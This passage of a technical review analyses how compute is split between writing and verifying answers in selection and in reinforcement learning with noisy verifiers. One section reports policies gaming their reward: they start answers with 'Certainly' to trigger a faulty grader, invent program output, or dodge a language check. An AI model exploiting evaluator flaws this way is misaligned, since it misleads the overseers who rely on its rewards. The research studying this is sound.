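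Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes far more compute than writing the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the compute for writing the answers. Using it in place of the verifiers cut the compute for checking by 99.97% and the total, including the answers, by 97.3%. They trained it on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the other 20%, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work on unfamiliar tasks.

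Weaver's assumption that judges make independent errors is also doubtful, because Iyengar measured shared mistakes on MATH-500 among judges from Weaver's own published data. In the same data, choosing the answer with Weaver's highest combined score succeeded on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems. On a set of 646 GPQA questions, it succeeded on only about 43%, while a single call to a random judge succeeded on 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on the smaller Diamond subset of GPQA, so the method's value seems to depend heavily on the questions.

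### Fewer answers and longer checks

In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Singhi and colleagues. They prompted reasoning models to check answers at length, both as a whole and one step at a time, and compared them with direct scorers, which write nothing. Across three answering models and seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and code, reasoning evaluators choosing among 8 answers did at least as well as direct scorers choosing among 64, with similar or less compute.

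The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Singhi and colleagues compared checking against majority voting, while Kim and colleagues compared it against picking the answer that a direct scorer rates highest. Montgomery and colleagues found that picking the highest-scored answer fell 5.8 points short of voting on AIME, so Kim and colleagues' baseline is easier to beat. The reasoning evaluators' advantage was also especially large on code, where a simple vote is of little use because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Long checks are therefore most attractive where voting works poorly.

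The way an evaluator uses its compute can matter as much as the amount it gets. Kim and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same compute to judge one answer. The task was to find the first mistake in a written solution, which had about 7.6 steps on average. The reasoning model QwQ-32B either checked the whole solution eight times and took the majority verdict, or checked each step once. Eight whole checks raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms, from 74.5 to 76.8, while checking step by step raised it to 79.3. A 7B model gained even more from the step-by-step method.

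### Adapting to each question

All of the plans above fix the number of answers and verdicts in advance, although an easy question needs few of either. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, studied a system that adjusts these numbers as it runs. It has a scorer that takes little compute and a verifier that takes a lot but is always right, such as a full set of hidden tests. The system writes, scores and verifies answers until one passes, and the aim is to minimize total compute.

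If the system knew how scores relate to correctness, the best policy would be a simple threshold. It should verify an answer only if the answer's chance of passing, h, exceeds a break-even value τ, which solves:

c_ver × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × c_rew

c_ver is the compute needed for one verification, c_rew is the compute needed to write and score one answer, and E is the average over the answers the model writes. The lowest achievable expected compute is c_ver / τ.

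Suppose writing and scoring an answer takes 1 unit of compute and verifying it takes 10. One answer in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of passing, while the rest have a 1% chance. The equation becomes 10 × 0.1 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ is 0.25 and finding a passing answer takes an expected 10 / 0.25 = 40 units. The system should verify the high-scoring answers and drop the others. Verifying every answer would take 186 units on average.

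In practice these chances are unknown. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds, doubling the budget each time. In each round it generates new answers, ranks them by score together with the unverified ones from earlier rounds, and verifies those at the top. They proved that its expected compute is at most 154 times the optimum, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. The bound is loose, and it matters mainly because it holds for questions of any difficulty.

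In experiments, ADAP solved all 27 competition mathematics problems with 2.9 times less compute than the most efficient fixed plan that also solved them all, and all 83 programming problems with 5.5 times less. A fixed plan that used the same average compute as ADAP succeeded in only 74.4% of trials on mathematics and 88% on programming. These sets exclude every problem that the model never solved, which removed 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. On an unsolvable problem, ADAP would keep using compute until something stopped it. The experiments also assume that each verification takes 10 units of compute, but comparing a number with an answer key takes almost none.

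Iyengar found a smaller benefit from a related idea on programming-contest problems: stopping at the first accepted answer and using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 points. The models never solved most of these problems, so moving compute between them could help little.

### Why more answers stop helping

Extra sampling cannot make up for the wrong answers that an imperfect verifier accepts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that write programs until one passes a set of unit tests. Resampling raises the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. They concluded that a weak model cannot match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one by resampling, whatever the budget. When wrong programs also did damage, the best number of attempts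 was often below 10.

Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. An answer is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system writes G answers and submits a random one of those accepted, its chance of success is:

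(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^G)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which does not depend on G. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as G grows. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model solves a problem one time in five. The success rate is 18% with one answer, 48% with four and 69% with sixteen. It can never exceed 69.2%, although sixteen answers include a correct one 97% of the time. With the same verifier, the limit is 16% on a problem that the model solves one time in fifty. The limit is lower on harder problems because the verifier has more wrong answers to accept.

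Many systems submit the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one. The limit on their accuracy depends on how often the very highest scores go to correct answers. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the shape of the verifier's ROC curve determines accuracy on a question. This curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the passing score changes. The paper also shows that drawing answers until one exceeds a set score gives higher accuracy than choosing the best of a fixed number at the same compute, although both methods approach the same limit.

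They also found that results at low compute generally cannot predict results at high compute, which makes a budget harder to plan. Success depends on how the verifier ranks ordinary answers when there are only a few to choose from, but with thousands it depends on the answers with the very highest scores, and a small test includes hardly any of those.

Wrong rejections cause a similar failure when the verifier intervenes earlier. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a verifier score unfinished solutions after every step, and the model continued only the most promising ones. They measured how often at least one finished solution was correct. Guided search beat plain sampling when each produced a single finished solution, in some cases by more than 20 points, but with 32 solutions it fell behind by about 5 to 10 points on grade-school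 problems and 20 to 30 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the model had at some step produced a start that could have led to the right answer, but the verifier had discarded every such start, whereas plain sampling discards none. The losses were worst on hard problems and on kinds of problem the verifier had not been trained on.

### From choosing to training

These results do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, partly because each answer takes more compute there. In selection the model only writes the answer, but in training it also learns from it, which quadruples the compute. By the formulas of the previous section, if a verifier of the model's own size reads an answer and writes twice as much, its verdict takes as much compute as three answers in selection but only three quarters of an answer in training. Wrong answers are also useful in training, as a contrast to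 the correct ones, but not in selection.

The larger difference is that selection uses a verdict once, while training repeatedly adjusts the policy to it. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared the two uses by corrupting one verifier in the same way for both. The model was OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, and the task was grade-school mathematics. Hou started with an exact grader and either reversed a random share of its verdicts or replaced it with a check of the answer's format alone. For selection, the verifier chose among 32 answers from the untrained model. For training, it supplied the rewards for 80 steps of GRPO with eight answers per question, and the exact grader then measured the result.

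| Verifier | Accuracy, selection | Share of gain kept | Accuracy, training (two runs) | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | – | 18.3% | – |
| Exact grader | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% (one run) | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% | measured on other questions | 61%, 83% |
| Format only | 21.3% | almost none | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

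Reversing a tenth of the verdicts removed almost half of the gain from selection but had no measurable effect on training. In selection, one wrong acceptance can decide the outcome. Of 32 answers to an average question, about 25 are wrong, and the verifier with reversed verdicts accepts two or three of them along with about six correct ones. On hard questions, it accepts more wrong answers than correct ones. Training combines more than 20,000 verdicts over the 80 steps, and random errors largely cancel because they push the policy in no consistent direction.

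Random reversals of verdicts shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which would undo a uniform shrinking of the rewards, but here the rewards are still 0 or 1 and their spread does not shrink with the difference. Hou's claim that GRPO exactly removes the average effect of the noise is therefore too strong. On a question that the policy solves one time in five, reversing 10% of verdicts reduces the average difference in advantage from 2.5 to about 1.8. Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each update, can compensate for much of this reduction because it scales updates to their recent size.

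The experiment used only one model, one easy task and a single run with the exact grader. More importantly, random reversals are not errors that the policy can learn to trigger. The format check is closer to that kind of error, and the policy learned to satisfy it in 97% of its answers. But the check rewards well-formed answers whether they are correct or wrong, so it does not push the policy toward wrong ones.

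Selection leaves the model unchanged, so p and f are fixed, but training changes both and, by Iyengar's formula, can move the limit in either direction. For the verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, 69% of accepted answers are correct when the policy is right one time in five. If training raises that to one time in two, the share rises to 90%. If the policy is still right one time in five but learns a style of wrong answer that the verifier accepts 60% of the time, the share falls to 27%.

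Some evidence suggests that f depends on which model writes the answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, but 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Reward models were also more lenient toward the stronger of two models on MATH-500, but the difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the passing score for each model, an adjustment that isn't possible with a set of tests because it has no such score.

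## Whether more answers can make up for a less reliable evaluator

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train on many answers scored by an error-prone evaluator that uses little compute, or on fewer answers scored by a more reliable one. In Hou's experiment, reversing a tenth of the verdicts had no measurable effect on training, because random errors largely cancel over thousands of answers. This suggests that a developer could make up for a poor evaluator by generating more answers. The number needed depends on how often the evaluator errs, and generating more answers would not make up for every kind of error.

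### How random errors weaken the reward

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on anything else about the question or the answer. Suppose an evaluator accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and acceptance earns a reward of 1. For a policy that is right with probability p:

average reward of a correct answer − average reward of a wrong answer = t − f = J

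average reward of the policy = tp + f(1 − p) = f + Jp

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. In the first line, random errors shrink the expected difference in reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J. In the second line, f adds the same amount whatever the policy does, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average reward.

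### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow training down or also change where it ends. Their model follows one question at a time and tracks the probability p that the policy answers it correctly. Under GRPO, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the simplest version of the model, p then changes at the rate

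dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. Above 0, p climbs toward 1. At 0 there is no learning, and below 0 the policy gets steadily worse. As long as J is positive, p approaches 1 however small J is, and a smaller J only makes it take longer. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect evaluator.

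They tested this on Python problems by reversing test results at random. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote eight answers to each of 10,239 problems and trained for 1,410 steps, or two passes over the data. They ran each setting five times, then measured the policy on 594 other problems using error-free tests. The policy solved 12.8% of those problems before training.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
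|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Learning reversed when J was below 0, as the model predicts, and above 0 the gains were roughly proportional to J. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

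The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because of σ. When the policy solves 13% of problems, the evaluator that rejects 70% of correct answers accepts only about 4% of all answers, so σ is small and J/σ is about 1.6. The evaluator that accepts 70% of wrong answers accepts about 74% of all answers, and J/σ is only 0.7. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous, but their formula implies that false negatives are worse once the policy is right more than half the time. If errors are random, false positives should therefore do more harm on hard questions and false negatives more on easy ones.

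One well-known result seems to contradict the prediction for J = 0. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, completely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the limit on how far each update can shift probabilities happens to strengthen a useful habit the model already had. Another is that the model had seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result is a reason to distrust tests of noisy evaluators that use only this model and benchmark.

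### A cheap evaluator or a careful one

The index J also gives a rough way to compare evaluators that need different amounts of compute. The following derivation is an illustration, not a published result.

An update averages over many answers. Random errors multiply the useful part of that average by J, while the random scatter around it shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, n. The ratio of signal to scatter is therefore proportional to J√n, and keeping it constant takes 1/J² times as many answers as a perfect evaluator would need. Each answer costs c_g to generate and learn from and c_v to judge, so the compute for a given amount of signal is proportional to

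(c_g + c_v) / J²

If generating an answer takes 10 units of compute (c_g = 10), a checker that uses no compute and has J = 0.5 scores 10 / 0.25 = 40. A judge that uses 10 units per verdict and has J = 0.9 scores 20 / 0.81, or about 25. The judge doubles the compute per answer but delivers the same signal with 38% less compute overall. It would remain the better choice until a verdict took about 22 units, more than twice as much as generating the answer.

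A better evaluator is worth using if it raises the compute per answer by a smaller factor than the square of the factor by which it raises J. In the earlier example of a 32B policy writing 4,000-token answers, an 8B judge that writes 1,000 tokens adds 8% to the compute per answer, so its J must be at least 4% higher than that of a checker that uses no compute. A 32B judge that writes 4,000 tokens adds 50%, so its J must be at least 22% higher. That is impossible if the checker's J is above 0.82, because J cannot exceed 1.

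The table applies the formula to published error rates. The rates for the rule-based checker and the language-model verifier come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured the rates for the three reward models in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

| Evaluator | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Answers needed, relative to a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
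| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| Language-model verifier, mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B reward model, mathematics | 32.4% | 21.6% | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 23.3% | 53% | 0.24 | 18 |

The rule assumes that errors are random and independent from one answer to the next, and that their rates stay the same throughout training, although evaluators can get worse as the policy improves. It also assumes that scatter is what limits learning. If each update already averages over so many answers that scatter hardly matters, a lower J only makes the steps smaller. By Rad and colleagues' estimate, the number of steps then grows as 1/J instead of 1/J². The free checker in the example would score 10 / 0.5 = 20 and the judge 20 / 0.9 ≈ 22, so the free checker would be slightly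 better. If the trainer can restore the size of the steps by raising the learning rate, a low J matters even less.

On very hard questions, the rule is wrong in the other direction. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, a perfect evaluator leaves the policy unchanged, but one that accepts 10% of wrong answers will accept at least one of the eight 57% of the time. The update then makes a wrong answer more likely. The formula leaves out the variation this adds to the updates.

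### Adding answers in practice

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested directly whether more answers can compensate for an evaluator's errors. They trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using an exact checker whose verdicts they reversed at random. They tried every combination of six false-positive rates and six false-negative rates, from 0 to 50%, with 8, 16 or 32 answers per question. This took 108 runs for each policy, each a single pass over the data.

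Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted formulas to their results and estimated that each doubling of the number of answers added 3.4 points to the larger policy's final accuracy and 6.2 points to the smaller one's. More answers helped at every error rate, but the accuracy gap between training with clean and noisy rewards persisted. They conclude that compute cannot substitute for a good verifier, and that reducing false negatives is the more effective use of effort.

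The first conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The 1/J² rule already predicts a gap between runs with equal numbers of answers, since the noisy run needs more answers to match the clean one. In a smaller set of runs with equal rates of both errors, they varied the number of answers from 4 to 64. The larger policy did better with 64 answers and 30% of verdicts reversed (J = 0.4) than with 4 answers and no errors. Under the rule, the noisy run needs 25 answers to match the clean one, so 64 should be enough. The smaller policy did better with 64 answers and 40% of verdicts reversed (J = 0.2) than with 4 answers and no errors, although the rule puts the number needed at 100. More answers can therefore make up for random errors, but these runs used 16 times as many to beat a clean run that had only 4. The larger policy also stopped improving at high numbers of answers when errors were rare.

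The advice about false negatives has weak support. For the larger policy, the fitted formula predicts that a checker whose only error is rejecting 27% of correct answers will train a policy 8 points better than a perfect checker would. This is hard to believe, and it contradicts the paper's statement that false negatives always hurt. For the smaller policy, the formula predicts that a 30% false positive rate lowers performance by 6 points, while a 30% false negative rate lowers it by only 2. The smaller policy was right less often, so the difference between the two policies fits the pattern that Rad and colleagues' formula predicts, but with one run per setting it could also be chance.

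Why the gap persisted is unclear. One candidate is the penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model, which Mitsuhashi and colleagues used and Rad and colleagues turned off in their experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under a fixed penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. The push from the reward shrinks with J, while the pull of the penalty does not. In their model, the final accuracy p on a question satisfies

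log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p_ref / (1 − p_ref)) + J / (βσ)

where p_ref is the accuracy of the reference copy and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference copy is right one time in five. With β = 1, the policy ends at 68% under a perfect evaluator but at only 41% if a quarter of verdicts are reversed. With β = 0.01, the strength that Mitsuhashi and colleagues used, it ends above 99.9% in both cases. At that strength the penalty is unlikely to be the reason, at least if this idealized model is roughly right.

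Training time is a second possible explanation, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues chose a single pass because the training reward had leveled off well before the end. A third is that, with a constant learning rate, random variation in the updates can hold a policy below the level that the average update would reach. Such variation would also explain why more answers helped.

The harm from random errors also varies widely between models. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, an evaluator with J = 0.3 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 27 points. These experiments omitted the usual limit on how far one update can shift probabilities, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. At J = 0.4, Hou's small policy kept most of its gain, but according to the survey, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in a study that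 reversed the rewards for 30% of questions.

Part of the loss can be recovered without generating more answers. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate an evaluator's error rates from labelled examples and use them to correct each reward. In the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, this amounts to multiplying every advantage by 1/J. At J = 0.5, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0% to 68.5% on grade-school mathematics, above the 65.7% it reached with clean rewards. On Qwen3-4B at J = 0.3, it recovered only 7 of the 27 lost points. By their bound, estimating a J of 0.5 to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 880 correct and 880 wrong answers, all labelled.

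### Errors that answers share

Generating more answers to the same question averages out the evaluator's errors only if the errors differ between answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared errors that affect single answers with errors that affect a whole group of answers at once. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks with three unit tests each and reversed 10% of the results in both cases. The best score on 90 other tasks was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with results reversed for whole groups, and 0.864 with results reversed for single answers. Most of these settings had only a few runs.

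Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − 2e)A, which is J times the clean value. As long as e is below 1/2, the policy takes more steps in the right direction than in the wrong one. Reversing the rewards of individual answers also changes the group's average and spread, which distorts the advantages of the other answers.

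A reversed group stays reversed whether it has 8 answers or 64, so only more questions can average out this kind of error. Real checkers make such errors. For example, a rule-based checker that doesn't recognize the format of one correct answer is likely to reject others like it. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the answers' shared difficulty may account for some of it. With such a checker, extra compute should go to new questions rather than more answers per question. Repeated verdicts from the same evaluator have a similar limit.

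### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The largest failures come from errors that depend on something the policy can control. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared these systematic errors with random ones on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. Policies trained with exact rewards went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

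Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Even when the evaluator rejected every answer in English, the policies still learned arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B avoided rejection by answering in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B did so by inserting repetitive words that misled the program used to detect the language.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. In one experiment, the evaluator also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to start its answers with that word, so the evaluator accepted all of them and learning stopped. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the policy ended at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% under exact rewards. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy learned to write a program and make up its output instead of doing the calculation.

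Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by a trigger's conditional advantage. To compute it, they score a set of answers with the exact evaluator and average the advantages of those that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive value led to a plateau, where quality improves and then stalls. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

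You can't tell any of this from an evaluator's J before training. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the evaluator accepted wrong answers close to the true value, and learning plateaued. When they had it accept only near misses on one side of the true value, it made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse. A one-sided error consistently pushes the policy toward answers that are too high or too low.

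Generating more answers doesn't help against such errors, because a trigger pushes in the same direction in every group and so doesn't average out. With more answers, the policy may also find the trigger sooner. If one answer in a hundred contains it, a group of 8 has an 8% chance of including at least one such answer, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

Plesner and colleagues saw what may be the same failure with real judges. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30B-parameter judge, the policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when the tests themselves supplied the reward. With a 4B judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger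 share of the programs the 4B judge accepted were wrong.

Plesner and colleagues did only one training run per judge. They measured each judge's precision on programs from the policy it trained, so part of the difference in precision may reflect worse programs. They also caution that the curves do not prove that the policy exploited a particular weakness. The larger judge, which trained the better policy, needs far more memory, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token. It therefore takes about a quarter less compute than the 4B judge for verdicts of the same length.

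### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others find that noisy rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of this conflict disappears once random errors are separated from exploitable ones. Random errors mostly delay learning, though they can lower the final result when the budget is fixed or the penalty for drifting is strong. Exploitable errors cause learning to plateau or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. The table gives further cases from the survey.

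| Error | Can the policy exploit it? | Effect on real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards reversed for 40% of questions | No | 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Unit tests that accept some wrong programs | Not in this case | Training reward up 8.4 points, results on new problems almost unchanged |
| Answer keys replaced by the model's own wrong answers | No | Loss of 1.5 points at 10% of questions and 9.8 at 100% |
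| Step-by-step scorer used to reward whole answers | Yes | Grade-school mathematics down from 71.1% to 31.2% |
| Judge that accepts some empty answers | Yes | Collapse in 5 of 10 runs, mostly to empty answers |

The third row shows that errors can be harmful without being exploitable. Rewarding a model's own wrong answers strengthens mistakes it already tends to make. The last row shows how much depends on chance, since half of the runs with the same judge and task never collapsed. Gupta and Joshi also note that some models never find an exploit that others do, so an evaluator that was safe for one policy may not be safe for another.

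The (c_g + c_v) / J² rule is therefore useful only for comparing evaluators whose errors the policy can't exploit, and even then J has to be measured on answers like the policy's own. El Mansouri and colleagues tested two reward models for mathematics, and AceMath-7B-RM had the higher J, 0.59 against 0.46. Yet without correction it trained the worse policy in both of their comparisons using GRPO without division by the spread. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% with it and 64.0% with the other model. A likely reason is that they measured the error rates using wrong answers made by altering numbers in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be much harder to spot.

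Using a careful evaluator only some of the time can reduce the compute per answer but increase the compute per useful answer. Egashira and colleagues found that switching to the exact evaluator at every tenth step largely removed the plateaus, while preventing a collapse required switching at every second step. In most cases the policy still learned the trigger and the faulty evaluator ended up accepting everything, after which the policy learned nothing from the steps that evaluator judged. With the earlier figures of 10 units of compute for an answer and 10 for a careful verdict, using the careful evaluator at every tenth step takes an average of 11 units per answer instead of 20. But once the faulty evaluator, which uses no compute, accepts everything, only one answer in ten provides any signal, so each useful answer takes 110 units.

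## How many verdicts to buy for each answer

Averaging several verdicts on an answer evens out the differences between a judge's runs, but every extra verdict takes compute that could have produced another answer. Whether the extra verdicts are worth it depends on how much of the judge's error changes from run to run. This part is noise. The rest is bias, which recurs whenever the judge reads that answer, for instance because the judge believes a false theorem or overrates confident prose:

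verdict = quality of the answer + bias on that answer + noise in that verdict

Averaging K verdicts divides the squared noise by K but does not change the bias. If a judge on a ten-point scale has a bias of 1 point and typical noise of 2 points, the mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 with one verdict and 1 + 1 = 2 with four, and it stays above 1 however many are averaged.

### The best number for a fixed budget

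Leave bias aside for now, and suppose the trainer wants to estimate the average quality of the policy's answers as precisely as possible. Let σ_q be the spread of quality between answers and σ_v the spread of the noise between verdicts. With G answers and K verdicts on each, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_q² + σ_v²/K) / G

A budget B pays for G = B / (c_g + K × c_v) answers. Substituting this and multiplying out gives

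(σ_q² c_g + σ_v² c_v + K σ_q² c_v + σ_v² c_g / K) / B

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

K = (σ_v / σ_q) × √(c_g / c_v)

If the two spreads are equal and a verdict takes a sixteenth as much compute as an answer, K is 4 and judging takes a fifth of the budget. If the spreads are equal but a verdict takes as much compute as an answer, K is 1 and judging takes half. The table shows the first case for a budget with enough compute to generate 1,000 answers if none were judged.

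| Verdicts per answer | Answers | Judging's share of compute | Compute for the same precision, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 941 | 6% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 889 | 11% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 800 | 20% | 1 |
| 8 | 667 | 33% | 1.08 |
| 16 | 500 | 50% | 1.36 |

A trainer who uses half or twice the best number of verdicts needs only 8% more compute, so a rough estimate of the spreads is enough.

The ratio of the spreads depends on the question as well as on the judge. For example, a judge might accept or reject each answer and err at random in one verdict out of ten. If the policy solves the question half the time, the ratio is 0.75, and K is 3 when a verdict takes a sixteenth of the compute of an answer. If the policy solves it one time in fifty, nearly all answers are wrong, so quality varies little between them, and the ratio rises to 2.7 and K to about 11.

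Storing what the judge has read also raises K. In the earlier example of a 32B policy with an 8B judge that writes 1,000 tokens, an answer takes 1,024 trillion operations. A verdict takes 80 trillion if the judge rereads the answer each time, so with equal spreads K is 3.6. If the judge reads the answer only once, the 64 trillion operations for reading are added to the answer's total, each verdict takes 16 trillion, and K rises to 8. For a 32B judge that writes 4,000 tokens, K is 1.4 without reuse and 2.2 with it.

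Statisticians call this calculation two-stage sampling and use it to decide, for example, how many towns a survey should visit and how many households it should interview in each. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives the same square root for the number of prompts and the number of answers to each, but its analysis concerns how precisely one can measure a finished policy. When every answer takes the same compute and prompts take none, a simpler version of that analysis recommends one answer per prompt. This wouldn't work for training with GRPO, which has to compare several answers to the same prompt.

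The formula for K is also only approximate for training. A policy update weights the text of each answer by its advantage, and noise in the verdicts adds variance to the update much as it does to an average. But the formula ignores the chance that an extra answer is the first correct one in its group, which matters most on hard questions. On those questions the formula recommends many verdicts per answer, even though generating more answers would raise the chance of finding a correct one.

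### Voting with a single judge

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed a judge to benefit from repeated verdicts. The judge, DeepSeek-GRM, is a 27B model that scores answers to general requests, which have no answer key. On each run it writes principles (criteria suited to the request), critiques the answers against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

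Voting means running the judge K times, shuffling the answers before each run, and adding up the scores. The judge produces different principles in different runs, so the total reflects several points of view. The total also distinguishes answers more finely than a single score does, since two answers that both get 7 in one run seldom tie over 32 runs.

A plain sum gives runs with poor principles the same weight as runs with good ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second 27B model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a given set of principles and critiques leads to the right verdict. Only the half of the runs it rates highest count toward the total. The table gives the average score on four sets of judging tests.

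| Judge | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, random sampling | 1 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, most probable token at each step | 1 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, votes | 8 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, votes | 32 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, votes filtered by the meta reward model | 8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, votes filtered by the meta reward model | 32 | 72.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1 | 70.5 |
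| GPT-4o | 1 | 71.3 |

The paper reports that voting over 32 random runs of the judge gains 3.1 points over one random run. A single run without randomness, in which the judge always takes the most probable token, gains 2 of those points, so voting 32 times adds 1.1 points over that run. Filtering is a better use of compute, since 8 filtered runs beat 32 unfiltered ones.

On Reward Bench, one of the test sets, 32 votes from the 27B judge roughly matched one verdict from a 671B judge trained by a similar method, and 8 filtered votes did better. The paper concludes that repeated sampling can outperform a larger model. But the larger judge needs less compute, because it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion parameters per token. If all verdicts are equally long and share no computation, 32 from the small judge take over 20 times as much compute as one from the large judge,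 and the 8 filtered votes take at least six times as much. The small judge's advantage is that it needs far less memory.

Taking 32 votes instead of a single run without randomness raised DeepSeek-GRM's score on Reward Bench from 86.0 to 88.5, but added at most 0.6 points on each of the other three test sets. On the one where answers are objectively right or wrong, voting raised its score from 59.8 to 60.4, while a reward model of the same size that outputs a score without writing anything first reached 66.7. The judge's mistakes on that set seem to be mostly bias. All of these results measure accuracy on fixed test sets, and Liu, Wang and colleagues leave using the judge in policy training to future work.

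### Mistakes that judges share

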